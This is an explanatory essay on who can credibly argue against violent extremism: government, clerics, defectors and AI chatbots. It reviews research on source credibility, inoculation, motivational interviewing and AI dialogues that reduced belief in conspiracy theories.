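A mentor who visits every week has time to earn a young man's trust, whereas someone who sends him a video or offers him a chatbot has to start with the reputation they already have. Distrust of a speaker clearly weakens a message, so officials have worked hard to find better messengers. But researchers have barely tested which of the usual messengers works best.

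### Expertise and trustworthiness

Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy an audience takes a speaker to be. In 1953 the psychologists Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley distinguished expertise, which is knowing the truth, from trustworthiness, which is being willing to tell it. An intelligence agency may know more than anyone about a militant group, but people who think it lies will discount its warnings. A worried aunt may be honest but know nothing about the group. Audiences judge speakers differently, so the same speaker can be credible to one audience but not to another.

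*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the classic experiment. Sixty-one students at Yale University each read four short articles on current topics. The researchers attributed each article to a trusted source for some students and a distrusted one for others. For example, they attributed an article on whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of students considered trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1 percent trusted.

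Students learned about as much from either kind of source, answering 84 percent of factual questions correctly after reading trusted sources and 81.5 percent after reading distrusted ones. But trusted sources changed their opinions much more. Hovland and Weiss counted how often students moved towards an article's position and subtracted how often they moved away. The net figure was 23 percent for trusted sources and 6.6 percent for distrusted ones.

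On average, distrust made the articles less persuasive but did not reverse their effect. The only net shift away from an article's position was 3.8 percent, or one student out of 26, for a piece on the steel shortage by a distrusted columnist. Everyone read the articles, so the experiment had no control group that could reveal a backfire. Yale students also had little at stake in the steel shortage, whereas someone who sympathizes with a militant group may have friends in it.

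Four weeks later, the students were less sceptical of what the distrusted sources had written, apparently because they no longer connected the content with its author. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. It suggests that a survey taken straight after a government video could underestimate the video's eventual influence. But the students had read every article in class, so the finding doesn't apply to viewers who close a video when they see an official logo, before they hear its message.

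### Interest and likeness

People also consider why a speaker is saying something. A government at war with an armed group would call the group's leaders liars whether or not they were, so its accusation is almost no evidence that they are. A former member's accusation can be stronger evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a former member would call the leaders liars if they were, and a 20 percent chance if they weren't. The accusation should then multiply the listener's odds that they are liars by four. If he was 50 percent sure before, he should now be 80 percent sure.

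Speakers gain trust by arguing against their own apparent interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was far more persuasive when he called for stronger courts than when he called for weaker ones. A former extremist has a similar advantage, because he must admit a terrible mistake and may be risking revenge. He loses it if viewers think he is speaking to get a shorter sentence. A government could gain some of the same trust by admitting something embarrassing, such as civilian deaths from one of its air strikes.

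A speaker's similarity to the audience is distinct from credibility. A teenager from the viewer's housing estate may share his accent and problems but know nothing about Syria, while an elderly theologian from another country may be learned and honest but have nothing in common with him. Similarity can increase trust, since people tend to give members of their own group the benefit of the doubt, but it doesn't make anyone an expert. Campaigns often choose speakers who are both credible and similar to the audience. If such a campaign works, its evaluators can't tell which quality mattered unless they also test speakers who have only one of them.

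### Governments that sign their messages

The US State Department's best-known attempt to argue with extremists was a campaign called *Think Again Turn Away*. The department's Center for Strategic Counterterrorism Communications ran the campaign's English-language accounts on Twitter, Tumblr and YouTube (Carroll, 2014, *The State Department Is Fighting With ISIL on Twitter*). Staff replied directly to jihadists and worked openly under the department's name, according to Mother Jones' *The State Department Is Actively Trolling Terrorists on Twitter* (2014).

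Critics had two complaints. Rita Katz, whose company SITE Intelligence Group monitors jihadists online, objected to the campaign arguing with jihadists. National Review quotes her as saying that it was giving them "legitimacy and a stage". Any prominent speaker, however credible, could do the same by answering an obscure one. The second complaint was about the sender. MERIP's *Think Again, Turn Away from Lousy Public Diplomacy* (2015) argued that no messaging could make up for the invasion of Iraq, torture, drone strikes and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. This complaint concerns trustworthiness rather than expertise, since few people doubted that the United States knew a lot about Islamic State.

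Officials came to agree with much of this. In late 2015 six outside experts reviewed the programme for the White House and questioned whether the government should openly send such messages. They preferred to leave the messaging to third parties and liked a campaign built on defectors' stories. Their review took three weeks, and The Washington Post's *Panel casts doubt on U.S. propaganda efforts against ISIS* (2015) reported that none of them spoke Arabic or knew much about terrorist groups.

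The following July, the chairman of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs said that "nobody listened" to the Center's messages because they carried the State Department seal (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 2016). Richard Stengel, the department's head of public diplomacy, told the same hearing, "we are not always the best messengers for the message we want to deliver". He added in *Statement of Richard A. Stengel* (2016) that extremists could easily use official condemnations to recruit. By then, a new Global Engagement Center had replaced the old one, and it worked largely by supporting charities, foreign governments and religious leaders who could speak instead.

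The change of policy was reasonable, but none of these critics cited a comparison of the same messages with and without the seal. The campaign's sarcasm or its choice of opponents might have put people off just as much. Kazakh parents became less willing to vaccinate after official endorsements, which is better evidence that a government's name can do harm, though it concerns vaccines, not terrorism.

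### Clerics and former extremists

The 2020 trial with American Muslims is the most direct test of whether other speakers do better, because it attributed the same three texts to the US government, an imam and an Islamic State defector. The table shows how far average support for Islamic State differed from the control group's, first by speaker and then by theme. Bélanger and colleagues label these figures standardized, but their size suggests they are points on the seven-point scale.

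| Speaker or theme | Difference from control | p |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | −0.43 | .032 |
| Imam | −0.37 | .064 |
| US government | −0.31 | .078 |
| Political theme | −0.52 | .009 |
| Social theme | −0.37 | .059 |
| Religious theme | −0.22 | .258 |

The defector ranked first, and only his result fell below the usual significance threshold of .05. But every p-value in the table comes from a comparison with the control text, so these results don't show that a defector is more persuasive than a government. That would require a direct comparison of the two speakers, and the paper reports no such test averaged across the three themes.

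It does compare some individual messages. The defector's political message did significantly better than the government's religious one, but the two differed in theme as well as speaker. The two most successful messages, the defector's political one and the imam's social one, did not differ significantly in effectiveness.

The defector's lead over the government is 0.11 points. About 265 people read messages from each speaker, and answers varied with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. A rough calculation from these figures gives a plausible range for the true difference, from about 0.14 points in the government's favour to about 0.36 in the defector's. The trial therefore doesn't show which speaker is best. The gap between the political and religious themes was 0.30 points, nearly three times as large and much harder to attribute to chance.

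The trial also gave participants very weak cues about who was speaking. They read only that "an Islamic State defector has said" something, or that an imam or the government had. The defector had no name, face or story, and his text included no firsthand account. The trial did not measure whether participants found the speaker expert or honest. A real defector describing the day he decided to leave might be far more persuasive than this label, or far less if viewers disliked him.

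The imam did not significantly reduce support for Islamic State with the message that quoted the Quran, where a cleric's religious expertise would be expected to help most. Bélanger and colleagues point out that this contradicts a common assumption in policy. One possible reason is that readers expect any mainstream imam to condemn terrorism, so they learn little when he does. Someone drawn to a militant group might also think that an imam the authorities approve of works for them. The trial can't test either explanation.

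Audiences have mostly responded well to real former extremists. In several of the live-campaign evaluations that Treacy and colleagues reviewed, viewers considered former members or their families authentic. In one very small study, four in five participants thought the Islamic State defectors were credible and truthful. But in four reports on the Breaking the ISIS Brand project, some viewers called defectors fake, stupid or weak, or doubted that they were sorry.

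Viewers who call a defector fake, stupid or weak are objecting to different things. A viewer who calls him fake is questioning his honesty, and might respond to proof of his identity, such as photographs from his time in the group. One who calls him stupid may be questioning his judgement. One who calls him weak may believe every word and still despise him for leaving. More proof won't help with that viewer, but a speaker he admires might. Treacy and colleagues say it is unclear what effect these negative views had.

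### Whether to hide the sponsor

A government that has clerics or defectors deliver its message usually still pays for it, so it has to decide whether to disclose this. Some campaigns have disclosed the sponsor late. The State Department's "ISIS Land" video opened like Islamic State propaganda and named its real source only in the closing frame, according to Anchorage Daily News' *In a propaganda war against Islamic State* (2015). Late disclosure may keep people watching, but it probably doesn't stop them from distrusting the message. Hovland and Weiss also put the author's name at the end of each article, and readers were still less persuaded when the author was someone they distrusted.

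Other campaigns have hidden their sponsors. *The Ethical Dimensions of Public Service Advertisements in the Middle East* (Al-Rawi, 2013) describes a campaign called *Terrorism Has No Religion*, which began in Iraq around 2004 and tried to persuade Iraqis to cooperate with US-led forces. Its sponsors were unknown, which was not unusual there. The Washington Times (2006) reported on an Iraqi anti-terrorism advertisement whose backers described themselves as independent scholars, businesspeople and activists but would not give their names. Reporters who wrote to the only contact address received a standard reply.

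*Say No to Terror* began when the Iraqi campaign ended. It was aimed mainly at Saudis, and major Arab television channels carried its advertisements. *Making 'Noise' Online* found that the campaign's main stories matched what research recommended for counter-campaigns. But the sponsor was still anonymous, and the hostile YouTube comments analyzed in *The Anti-Terrorist Advertising Campaigns in the Middle East* show that a hidden sponsor can arouse suspicion before anyone exposes it.

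Naming the sponsor doesn't end suspicion either. In five of the evaluations that Treacy and colleagues reviewed, viewers expressed anger or mistrust towards a campaign's sponsor or channel, and some accused it of spreading propaganda against Islam. If an official sponsor gives its name, part of the audience may dismiss the message. But if it hides its role and someone finds out, people may dismiss everything the campaign has ever said, along with the clerics and charities that took part.

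A simple calculation shows when concealment could pay. Let g be the extra persuasion a campaign gains by hiding its sponsor, L the loss if people find out, and p the chance that they do. Concealment is worthwhile only if

(1 − p)g > pL

Suppose a government secretly funds a campaign, and exposure would do five times as much harm as secrecy does good. Secrecy is then worthwhile only if the chance of exposure stays below one in six. With a 5 percent chance of exposure each month, the cumulative chance would pass that limit in the fourth month. These numbers are invented, but the risk of exposure always accumulates, so anyone planning a campaign to last for years should expect people to discover who pays for it. The calculation also leaves out the objection that a government shouldn't deceive its own citizens about who is trying to change their minds.

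Some arrangements fall between full branding and secrecy. Saudi Arabia's Sakinah campaign against online radicalization operated as an independent organization with quiet state support, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2008), but such support can still be exposed. The Sawab Center in Abu Dhabi, a joint Emirati and American effort against Islamic State propaganda, is more open, since Stengel described it to Congress. An openly funded partner that controls its own content would have the least to fear from exposure. It could also show its independence by criticizing its funder, since statements against interest can earn trust. Treacy and colleagues found two evaluations that recommended naming sponsors, but no trial that compared these arrangements.

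### Machines as speakers

An AI persuader complicates the choice of messenger because it is both a machine and the product of whoever runs it. Research has mostly dealt with how people respond to the machine rather than to its operator. Psychologists have found that people sometimes prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, perhaps because they think of machines as objective, but that they judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a human's. A chatbot might therefore start with more trust than an official and lose it faster after one wrong date or invented quotation.

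Experiments so far suggest that it matters little to a message's persuasiveness whether people think it comes from an AI or a human. In research on conspiracy beliefs, Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some people that they were talking to a human expert when they were talking to an AI. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) report in *Just the Facts* that these people's beliefs weakened about as much as those of people who knew it was an AI. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested AI-generated messages about public policy on about 1,600 Americans. They labelled the same text as the work of an AI or of a human expert, or gave it no label. Most people believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly affect how much the messages changed their views.

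Another possibility is that people lower their guard because they think an AI is neutral. To test this, Costello and colleagues told 132 Americans in advance that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their confidence in the theory fell by 9.1 points out of 100, compared with 10.9 among people who weren't warned. That difference could easily be chance, but the experiment could only detect large differences, and the warning might have reduced the effect by anything from nothing to a little over half. Presenting the conversation as a debate made no detectable difference either.

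What the AI said mattered much more than the fact that it was a machine. When Costello and colleagues instructed it to persuade people without facts or reasoning, most of the effect disappeared. People who had changed their minds usually credited the AI's evidence, and far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise.

Participants who trusted AI more still tended to change their beliefs more. Before the conversations, they rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point of trust went with about 2.1 more points of belief change, so someone who answered 2 would be expected to move about 8.5 points less than someone who answered 6. Costello and colleagues stress that the AI still worked on people with fairly low trust, reducing belief by 10.7 points more than a conversation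 on an unrelated topic did. That figure is for people one standard deviation below average trust, so it is weaker evidence about those who trust AI least. Trust was also not randomly assigned, so some other trait might explain the pattern.

### Whether a hostile audience would see a neutral party

One view is that an AI is an unusually acceptable speaker. It has no career to protect and no relatives in the conflict, and it can answer the same question repeatedly without getting angry. A young man who would be ashamed to tell an imam that he admires a bomber might tell a chatbot. He might also find it easier to back down, because nobody he knows would see him lose the argument. If persuasion depends mainly on evidence, as Costello and colleagues' results suggest, a speaker needs only enough credibility for people to consider what it says.

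The opposing view is that people judge a chatbot by its owner's reputation. A person who thinks the state spies on Muslims has no reason to trust the state's chatbot more than its officials, and may trust it less, since software can record every word. He may also distrust an AI company's chatbot, especially if the company works with the government or removes posts he agrees with. The people who wrote the AI's instructions have a stake in the conversation, even if the AI itself has none. Some of the participants whom the AI failed to persuade complained that it lacked objectivity.

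The experiments favour the first view for the people they studied, American adults in paid online research, but they don't settle the matter for a hostile audience. The question about ChatGPT measures only dislike of new technology, and someone can dislike new technology without seeing the company behind it as an enemy. None of the experiments told participants that a police force or an interior ministry was running the chatbot. A useful test would recruit people who distrust the state and vary the named operator while keeping the chatbot's instructions the same.

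The source may matter most before the conversation begins, since people outside a study can ignore a chatbot as easily as they can close a video. An AI that persuades every kind of person who talks to it could still have no effect on those who most distrust its owner, because they would never start a conversation with it.

Hiding the fact that a persuader is an AI doesn't seem worth the risk. If people are about as persuadable when they know they are talking to an AI, then g in the formula above is close to zero, and even a small risk of exposure outweighs it. Hiding the operator is more tempting, because an unpopular ministry could gain a good deal by concealing its involvement. But suspicious users are likely to ask the chatbot who runs it, perhaps in their first message. It would then have to lie or refuse to answer, and viewers of *Say No to Terror* reacted badly to a sponsor that wouldn't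 identify itself.

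## Methods that leave the audience to do the arguing

A speaker the audience distrusts can still choose how much of the arguing to do. If people resist because a message threatens their freedom to decide, a campaign can give them questions and material and let them reach the conclusion themselves. It can also point out that recruiters threaten the same freedom, so that any reactance is directed at the recruiters. Experiments on extremism mostly favour these methods, but few involved people with any known attachment to an extremist group.

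### Inoculation step by step

Inoculation prepares people for a manipulative message before they meet it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines, which expose the body to a weakened germ so that it can fight the real one.

An inoculation message starts with a forewarning. An example in Compton (2021) tells readers that "people will try to change your mind" and that the arguments may be strong enough to make them doubt themselves. The message then presents a weakened version of such an argument and refutes it. A message for teenagers might warn that someone online, who may be kind and persuasive, could try to win them over. It might add that this person could say their parents don't care about a war abroad, then answer that parents can care deeply about a war and still not want their son to die in it.

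In that example the writer supplies the refutation. Psychologists call this passive inoculation, as opposed to active inoculation, in which people produce the refutation themselves. McGuire expected the active kind to work better, but *Inoculation theory in the post-truth era* (Compton, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021) treats the question as still open. It also reports that inoculation can protect people against arguments it never mentioned, and that the protection fades without reminders. A 2010 meta-analysis of 41 experiments, mostly on subjects other than extremism, found that inoculation had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations.

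### Turning reactance against the propaganda

Braddock (2018), in *The Efficacy of Communicative Inoculation as Counter-Radicalization*, tested inoculation on 357 Americans. All of them read left-wing or right-wing extremist propaganda, and about three-quarters read an inoculation message first. The table shows their average scores afterwards. The standardized effects are calculated from Braddock's figures. The last two scales appear to run to 100.

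| Outcome | Without inoculation | With inoculation | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing against the propaganda | 3.34 | 4.09 | 0.40 |
| Anger at the propaganda | 3.42 | 3.69 | 0.17 |
| Credibility of the extremist group | 56.5 | 46.8 | −0.32 |
| Intention to support the group | 45.0 | 35.4 | −0.29 |

*Vaccinating Against Hate* concludes that inoculation increased reactance to the propaganda and lowered the credibility of the group behind it, and that both changes were associated with less intention to support the group. Braddock found no direct link between inoculation and intention apart from these two effects. Whether the inoculation message came from a former extremist or a researcher made no detectable difference, and neither did the ideology of the propaganda.

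In *Autonomy supportive and reactance supportive inoculations both boost resistance to propaganda*, Wilbur, Sheldon and Cameron (2021) told 387 white participants recruited online that they were about to read extremist messages. One group also read a message on the theme "it is your choice to agree or not", another read one on the theme "don't let them manipulate you", and a control group read something neutral. Everyone then rated two anti-immigrant messages. The first two groups agreed with them less than the control group did, regardless of their politics or how prone they were to reactance.

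Neither theme depends on an argument about immigration, so a campaign can prepare such messages before it knows what the propaganda will contain. Wilbur valued this because he had worked against al-Qaeda recruitment as a military communications officer in Afghanistan. He recalls in Nazir (2021), *Communication researcher shows free will is key to combat online extremism*, that his side could start discrediting a video only after it came out, and that doing so took time.

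### Reactance or autonomy?

The two studies differ on why the warnings worked. Braddock traces part of the effect to reactance. Wilbur and his colleagues also measured reactance, but found that felt autonomy, the sense that one's choices are one's own, explained the effect of both their messages. Reactance did not explain the effect, even for the message designed to provoke it.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each study measured. Braddock treated counter-arguing and anger as the two parts of reactance, but only counter-arguing clearly increased (for anger, p = .08). A message full of refutations gives people something to argue with, so they might argue more without feeling that anyone had threatened their freedom. Braddock also didn't report a measure of felt autonomy, which may have risen too. Neither study randomly assigned people to feel reactance or autonomy, so both explanations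 rest on correlations.

*Boosting the Potency of Resistance* is better evidence for Braddock's side, though the study was not about extremism. According to *Inoculation theory revisited* (2025), some of its inoculation messages added a warning that opponents threatened readers' "very freedom to hold" their beliefs. Readers of those messages became angrier at the later attack, argued against it more and changed their attitudes less than readers of ordinary inoculation messages. But the added warning may also have reminded them of their autonomy, so the question remains open.

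For a campaign with a poor reputation, "it is your choice" seems safer than "don't let them manipulate you," because a reader who distrusts the government can easily apply the second message to the government.

*Testing Psychological Inoculation to Reduce Reactance to Vaccine-Related Communication* examined whether warning people that a message may sound bossy would inoculate them against their own reactance. The warning, given before an appeal for a fictitious vaccine, did not reduce reactance and in some cases was counterproductive.

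### Playing the recruiter

In the online game *Radicalise*, a form of active inoculation, players become Chief Recruitment Officer of the Anti-Ice Freedom Front, an absurd group that wants to blow up the polar ice caps with nuclear weapons. Over about 15 minutes, they pick a vulnerable person on social media, gain that person's trust, isolate them from friends and family, and push them to act. Saleh, Roozenbeek and colleagues chose the recruiter's role partly to avoid reactance, because players learn how someone might target them without being told they are vulnerable (*Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques*, 2021).

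Of the trial's 291 participants in the United Kingdom, 135 played *Radicalise* and 156 played Tetris. They then rated six invented WhatsApp conversations for manipulativeness on a seven-point scale. The *Radicalise* players averaged 6.22 and the Tetris players 5.64, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. The *Radicalise* players also gave higher vulnerability ratings to eight fictional people whom recruiters might target (a difference of 0.81 standard deviations), but not to two people with no particular vulnerability.

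All six WhatsApp conversations were manipulative, so the trial can't rule out that players became too suspicious of messages. They might, for example, mistake a youth worker for a recruiter, since both try to gain a young person's trust. Saleh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not recruit people at risk and can't tell whether players' beliefs changed or whether players would resist a real extremist.

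Lewandowsky and Yesilada (2021) came closer to measuring persuasion. People who first watched an inoculation video agreed less with Islamist and Islamophobic videos than people who had watched something unrelated. The same video worked against both kinds of propaganda, which would help campaigners who don't want to single out Muslims.

Inoculation can also reach large audiences cheaply. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) tested a 19-second Instagram advertisement about fearmongering on young British adults. In a later quiz, 60 percent of viewers recognized emotional manipulation in a headline, compared with 38 percent of a control group, and the gap was about as large five months later. But the groups were not fully randomized, viewers were eligible for the quiz only if they had watched at least half the advertisement,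 and about 1 percent of users responded. Recognizing manipulation in a headline about yoga and cancer is also much easier than resisting a friend who wants you to join a militia.

### Writing your own counter-narrative

Carthy and Sarma (2021), in *Countering Terrorist Narratives*, left even more of the arguing to the audience. The fullest account of the materials is in *How feasible is a counter-narrative in preventing radicalisation?* on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog. The 150 participants were undergraduates, and the propaganda was an invented text defending violence by Hamas, the Palestinian armed group. Some students received a generic counter-narrative with rational arguments against the violence, while others had to come up with their own.

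Students had already taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but those who check find that it costs 5p.

*Preventing violent radicalisation* (Carthy, 2020), the thesis that includes this experiment, reports that making their own counter-narrative reduced students' acceptance of terrorist violence, whatever their puzzle scores. The generic counter-narrative did worse overall. It seems to have backfired among the most reflective students, leaving them more accepting of Hamas's violence than if they had been "exposed to nothing at all", as the Leiden blog puts it. If the comparison is with students who hadn't read the propaganda either, the difference includes any effect of the propaganda itself. A fairer test of the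 counter-narrative would compare reflective students who read it after the propaganda with reflective students who read only the propaganda.

The sample is too small to settle much. Splitting 150 students evenly between four conditions gives about 37 per group, so a comparison of two groups has a margin of error of about 0.45 standard deviations. That sample is large enough to detect a large advantage for the self-made counter-narrative, but not to measure it precisely. The backfire is far less certain. If a third of the students counted as highly reflective, it would depend on about a dozen people in each group, with a margin of error of about 0.8 standard deviations.

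The result also seems at odds with the 2020 trial by Bélanger and colleagues, in which counter-narratives did worst with people who dislike ambiguity. Highly reflective people are a different group, perhaps nearly the opposite one. Both findings could be true, but together they do little to help a campaign predict who will react badly.

The advantage of self-made arguments is more plausible, since it fits the rest of the research on inoculation. Some of that advantage may still reflect politeness, because students who have just been told to argue against a text can guess which answers the researchers want. The students also had little to lose by arguing against it. A committed supporter of Hamas might refuse the task, or write a weak argument and become surer of their views.

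### Admitting that the other side has a point

A two-sided message presents the opposing view as well as its own. In *Two sides of the same coin?*, Schmitt, Caspari and colleagues (2021) gave 405 people a one-sided or a two-sided story about the debate in Germany over how many refugees to accept. Readers of the two-sided story showed less reactance. People with less reactance felt more involved in the story, and those who felt more involved had more positive attitudes toward refugees.

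This effect is indirect, and the later links in the chain are only correlations. The experiment also compared two stories, so it doesn't show that either was better than no story. But it does suggest that a campaign can mention the other side's case without provoking its audience. Leaving that case out may look like a trick to readers who already know it.

### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. It began as a way to help problem drinkers and suits people who are unsure whether to change. The counsellor listens, repeats back what she has understood, and pays special attention to "change talk", the client's own statements in favour of changing. If he resists, she doesn't argue, but she may help him notice a conflict between his values and his life. Suppose a militant says he fights to protect his family,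 and later mentions that he hasn't seen his children for a year. The counsellor could repeat the two statements together and ask what he makes of them.

There is decent evidence that the method helps with other offenders. In *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing with Justice-involved People*, Pinto e Silva, Gouveia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 studies of people convicted of crimes. Programmes that included motivational interviewing had better attendance, fewer dropouts and less reoffending than programmes without it. Fourteen of the studies were about violence against partners, and none were about extremism.

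Evidence from terrorism cases comes mainly from police interviews. Researchers analysed 804 tapes of interviews with 75 terrorism suspects in the United Kingdom, according to the University of Liverpool's *Compassionate approach to interrogation more effective, study shows*. Suspects engaged more and gave more information when interviewers used the skills of motivational interviewing, and much less when interviewers did the opposite. Laurence Alison, who led the research, said that even telling a suspect "It is in your best interest to talk" can create resistance where there was none. However, interviewers were not randomly assigned a style, and it is easier to be patient with a cooperative suspect. A suspect may also talk freely without changing any of his beliefs.

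*Motivational Interviewing for Deradicalization* argues that the method should transfer because behaviour changes in much the same way in any population, but this argument rests on analogy rather than a trial. The article recommends the method particularly where the goal is observable behaviour, so it suits disengagement better than deradicalization. A 2022 XCEPT review of prison programmes reports promising signs with terrorist detainees who are ambivalent or resistant, but notes that many programmes are too new to have been robustly evaluated.

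### What an AI conversation could borrow

None of these studies tested conversations with an AI, but designers could borrow several techniques from them. Suppose a young man tells a chatbot that an air strike killed his cousin and that only the militants are fighting back.

The AI could ask permission before offering its view, for example by asking whether he would like to hear what former members say about the group. This leaves him in control only if the AI accepts a refusal. Asking again two messages later would pressure him.

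An AI persuader could also ask a man who admires militants for his reasons, but it would have to choose its questions carefully. If it asks why he admires them, he will rehearse the case for joining. Motivational interviewers look for reasons to change, so a better question might be what would worry him if his younger brother joined. He will probably notice that "Don't you think they're using you?" is an accusation.

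If his grievance is true, the AI should concede it. If the strike killed civilians, the AI can say so plainly without agreeing that this justifies bombing a market. It shouldn't agree with claims it can't verify just to seem sympathetic, because he may repeat them to others as facts the AI confirmed.

Finally, it should let him change the subject or stop without begging him to stay, and let him come back later without having to admit that he was wrong.

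A chatbot that only listens politely may have little effect. The AI that Costello and colleagues used against conspiracy theories lost most of its effect when they told it to avoid facts and reasoning, so a chatbot probably needs to offer evidence once the user agrees to hear it. It should also be open about its purpose, because a user who discovers that a string of innocent questions was leading to a fixed conclusion may feel more manipulated than if the AI had stated its opinion at the start.

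### People who are already persuaded

An obvious objection is that inoculation comes too late for the people who matter most, those who already support a militant group. Braddock himself said in On the Media's *Neutralizing Hateful Propaganda* that preventing someone from becoming a violent extremist is much easier than bringing them back.

Compton and colleagues reply that some vaccines treat people who are already ill, and that "therapeutic" inoculation can likewise work on people who already hold the opposing view. Their best example is a 2007 experiment by Wood with 558 people who supported, opposed or had no firm view on agricultural biotechnology. All of them read an attack on the technology. In each group, those who had first read an inoculation message ended up more favourable to the technology than those who hadn't, and the effect was about as large among opponents as among supporters.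 Compton and colleagues also found no sign of backfire in research on contested science.

But the reviewers acknowledge that when the audience doesn't yet hold the view an inoculation message defends, the message is hard to distinguish from ordinary two-sided persuasion. Another experiment in their review gives the objection some support. British parents became more willing to vaccinate a child when they read arguments against vaccine conspiracy theories before the theories themselves, but not significantly so when they read the arguments afterwards. Also, few opponents of biotechnology would lose their friends by changing their minds, as members of extremist groups might.

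Recruiters can also use inoculation. A recruiter might tell a new member that his parents, his imam and the government will all call the group murderers, and then explain why they are wrong. This gives the member a forewarning, a weakened example and a refutation, so every later counter-narrative will seem to confirm the prediction. Carthy and Sarma suggest that the main task with such a person may be to reduce his resistance to hearing any challenge at all. Motivational interviewing suits this task better than a forewarning does, provided he has some doubts for the counsellor to draw out.

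## What AI persuaders have done in experiments

Conversations with AI have weakened belief in conspiracy theories in several randomized trials. AI-written replies to strangers' hateful posts have done much worse, and private AI conversations with people who post abuse did not measurably improve their behaviour. The trials differ too much to show exactly why, but factual argument clearly matters for changing factual beliefs.

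### One debunking dialogue

Suppose a woman believes that NASA faked the moon landings. She explains that the flag seems to wave in the footage, although the moon has no wind. A language model condenses her explanation into one statement, and she rates her confidence in it at 80, on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then replies that a horizontal rod along the top of the flag held it out. She answers that governments lie all the time. The model agrees that they sometimes do, but points out that thousands of people would have had to keep this secret for over 50 years. After another exchange or two, she rates the same statement again.

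The woman is invented, but the AI did use the arguments about the rod and the secret in the experiments for *Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues. Those experiments used a method from a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, which found unusually large effects (0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations) that were still present two months later.

These trials include only people who rate their belief at 50 or more, so some ratings would fall even without debunking. To account for this, a control group chats with the AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. In the second experiment for *Just the Facts*, belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after the debunking dialogue, but by only 1.4 points after an unrelated chat. Among people who started above 50, 23 percent of the debunking group ended below 50, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group.

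### Theories about two recent shootings

Models can learn from decades of rebuttals to conspiracy theories about the moon landings, but not to theories about events that have just happened. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested the method soon after two shootings, when little was known about them. They recruited Americans within 11 days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and about a week after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analysis covered 472 people with conspiratorial views about the first shooting and 1,042 about the second. Each person had a debunking dialogue, had an unrelated chat or read a list of 15 facts about the event.

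The dialogue lowered belief more than the unrelated chat did, by 7.0 points in the Trump study and 7.5 points in the Kirk study (standardized effects of 0.38 and 0.37). It also lowered belief more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 and 6.5 points. When almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the AI relied less on evidence than it did with older theories and more often urged people to wait for reliable information.

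In the Kirk study, participants also answered four questions about whether violence, threats and harassment were justified in politics. The dialogue made no detectable difference to their answers. Average support was 12.1 out of 100 after the dialogue and 12.0 after the unrelated chat. Support this low couldn't have fallen much, but it could have risen a lot, so the result is mildly reassuring about backfire.

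The evidence is mixed on whether debunking dialogues affect conspiracy beliefs about later events. Two months after the first Trump study, a second man was arrested for trying to assassinate Trump. People who had done the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden from most people. But the dialogue about Kirk had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later.

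Dropout and factual errors should worry anyone planning to deploy an AI persuader. In the Trump study, 32 people quit during or after the debunking dialogue, compared with three in the unrelated chat and none of those who read the list. The researchers counted everyone who quit as unchanged. Under harsher assumptions about these people, the comparisons with the unrelated chat mostly held, but those with the list became uncertain. In the Kirk study, the AI wrongly told 34 people that Kirk had not been murdered, probably because its training data ended before his death.

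### What does the work

*Just the Facts* removed or changed one feature of the dialogue at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points in the first experiment. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to inform people without trying to persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points. When they told it to be brief, it wrote about half as many words, and belief fell by 13.8 points. Neither drop was reliably different from the standard version's.

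Telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning cut the fall to 3.8 points. This AI still said the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91 percent of these conversations, its first message asked the participant to think about the people affected by the event, such as the victims of the 9/11 attacks. This AI was about as friendly as the standard version, so friendliness alone did not make up for the missing evidence.

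The second experiment tested whether conversation was necessary. A single message tailored to the person's stated reasons had about 79 percent of the full dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58 to 101 percent. The back-and-forth may therefore add to the effect, but much less than the evidence does.

In the first experiment, the researchers could be fairly sure of detecting a drop in the dialogue's effect only if a change removed more than half of it. They also removed facts, citations and logical argument together, so the results don't show which matters most.

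### Who responds less

The dialogue worked at every level of initial belief, including among the most convinced fifth of participants. This is good evidence that it doesn't backfire among the kind of firm believers who join online studies. It also lowered belief among people whose friends and family mostly believed the theory, by 7.3 points more than an unrelated chat did.

The AI's arguments moved participants less if they thought the counter-arguments they had heard before were weak, or if they were less willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence. The 2024 study measured this willingness about 12 days after the conversation. Even people well below average on it moved by 12.2 points. People who considered their theory very important to their worldview moved by 9.8 points and others by 14.7, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers looked for these patterns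 after seeing the data and tested many traits, so some may not reappear in a new sample.

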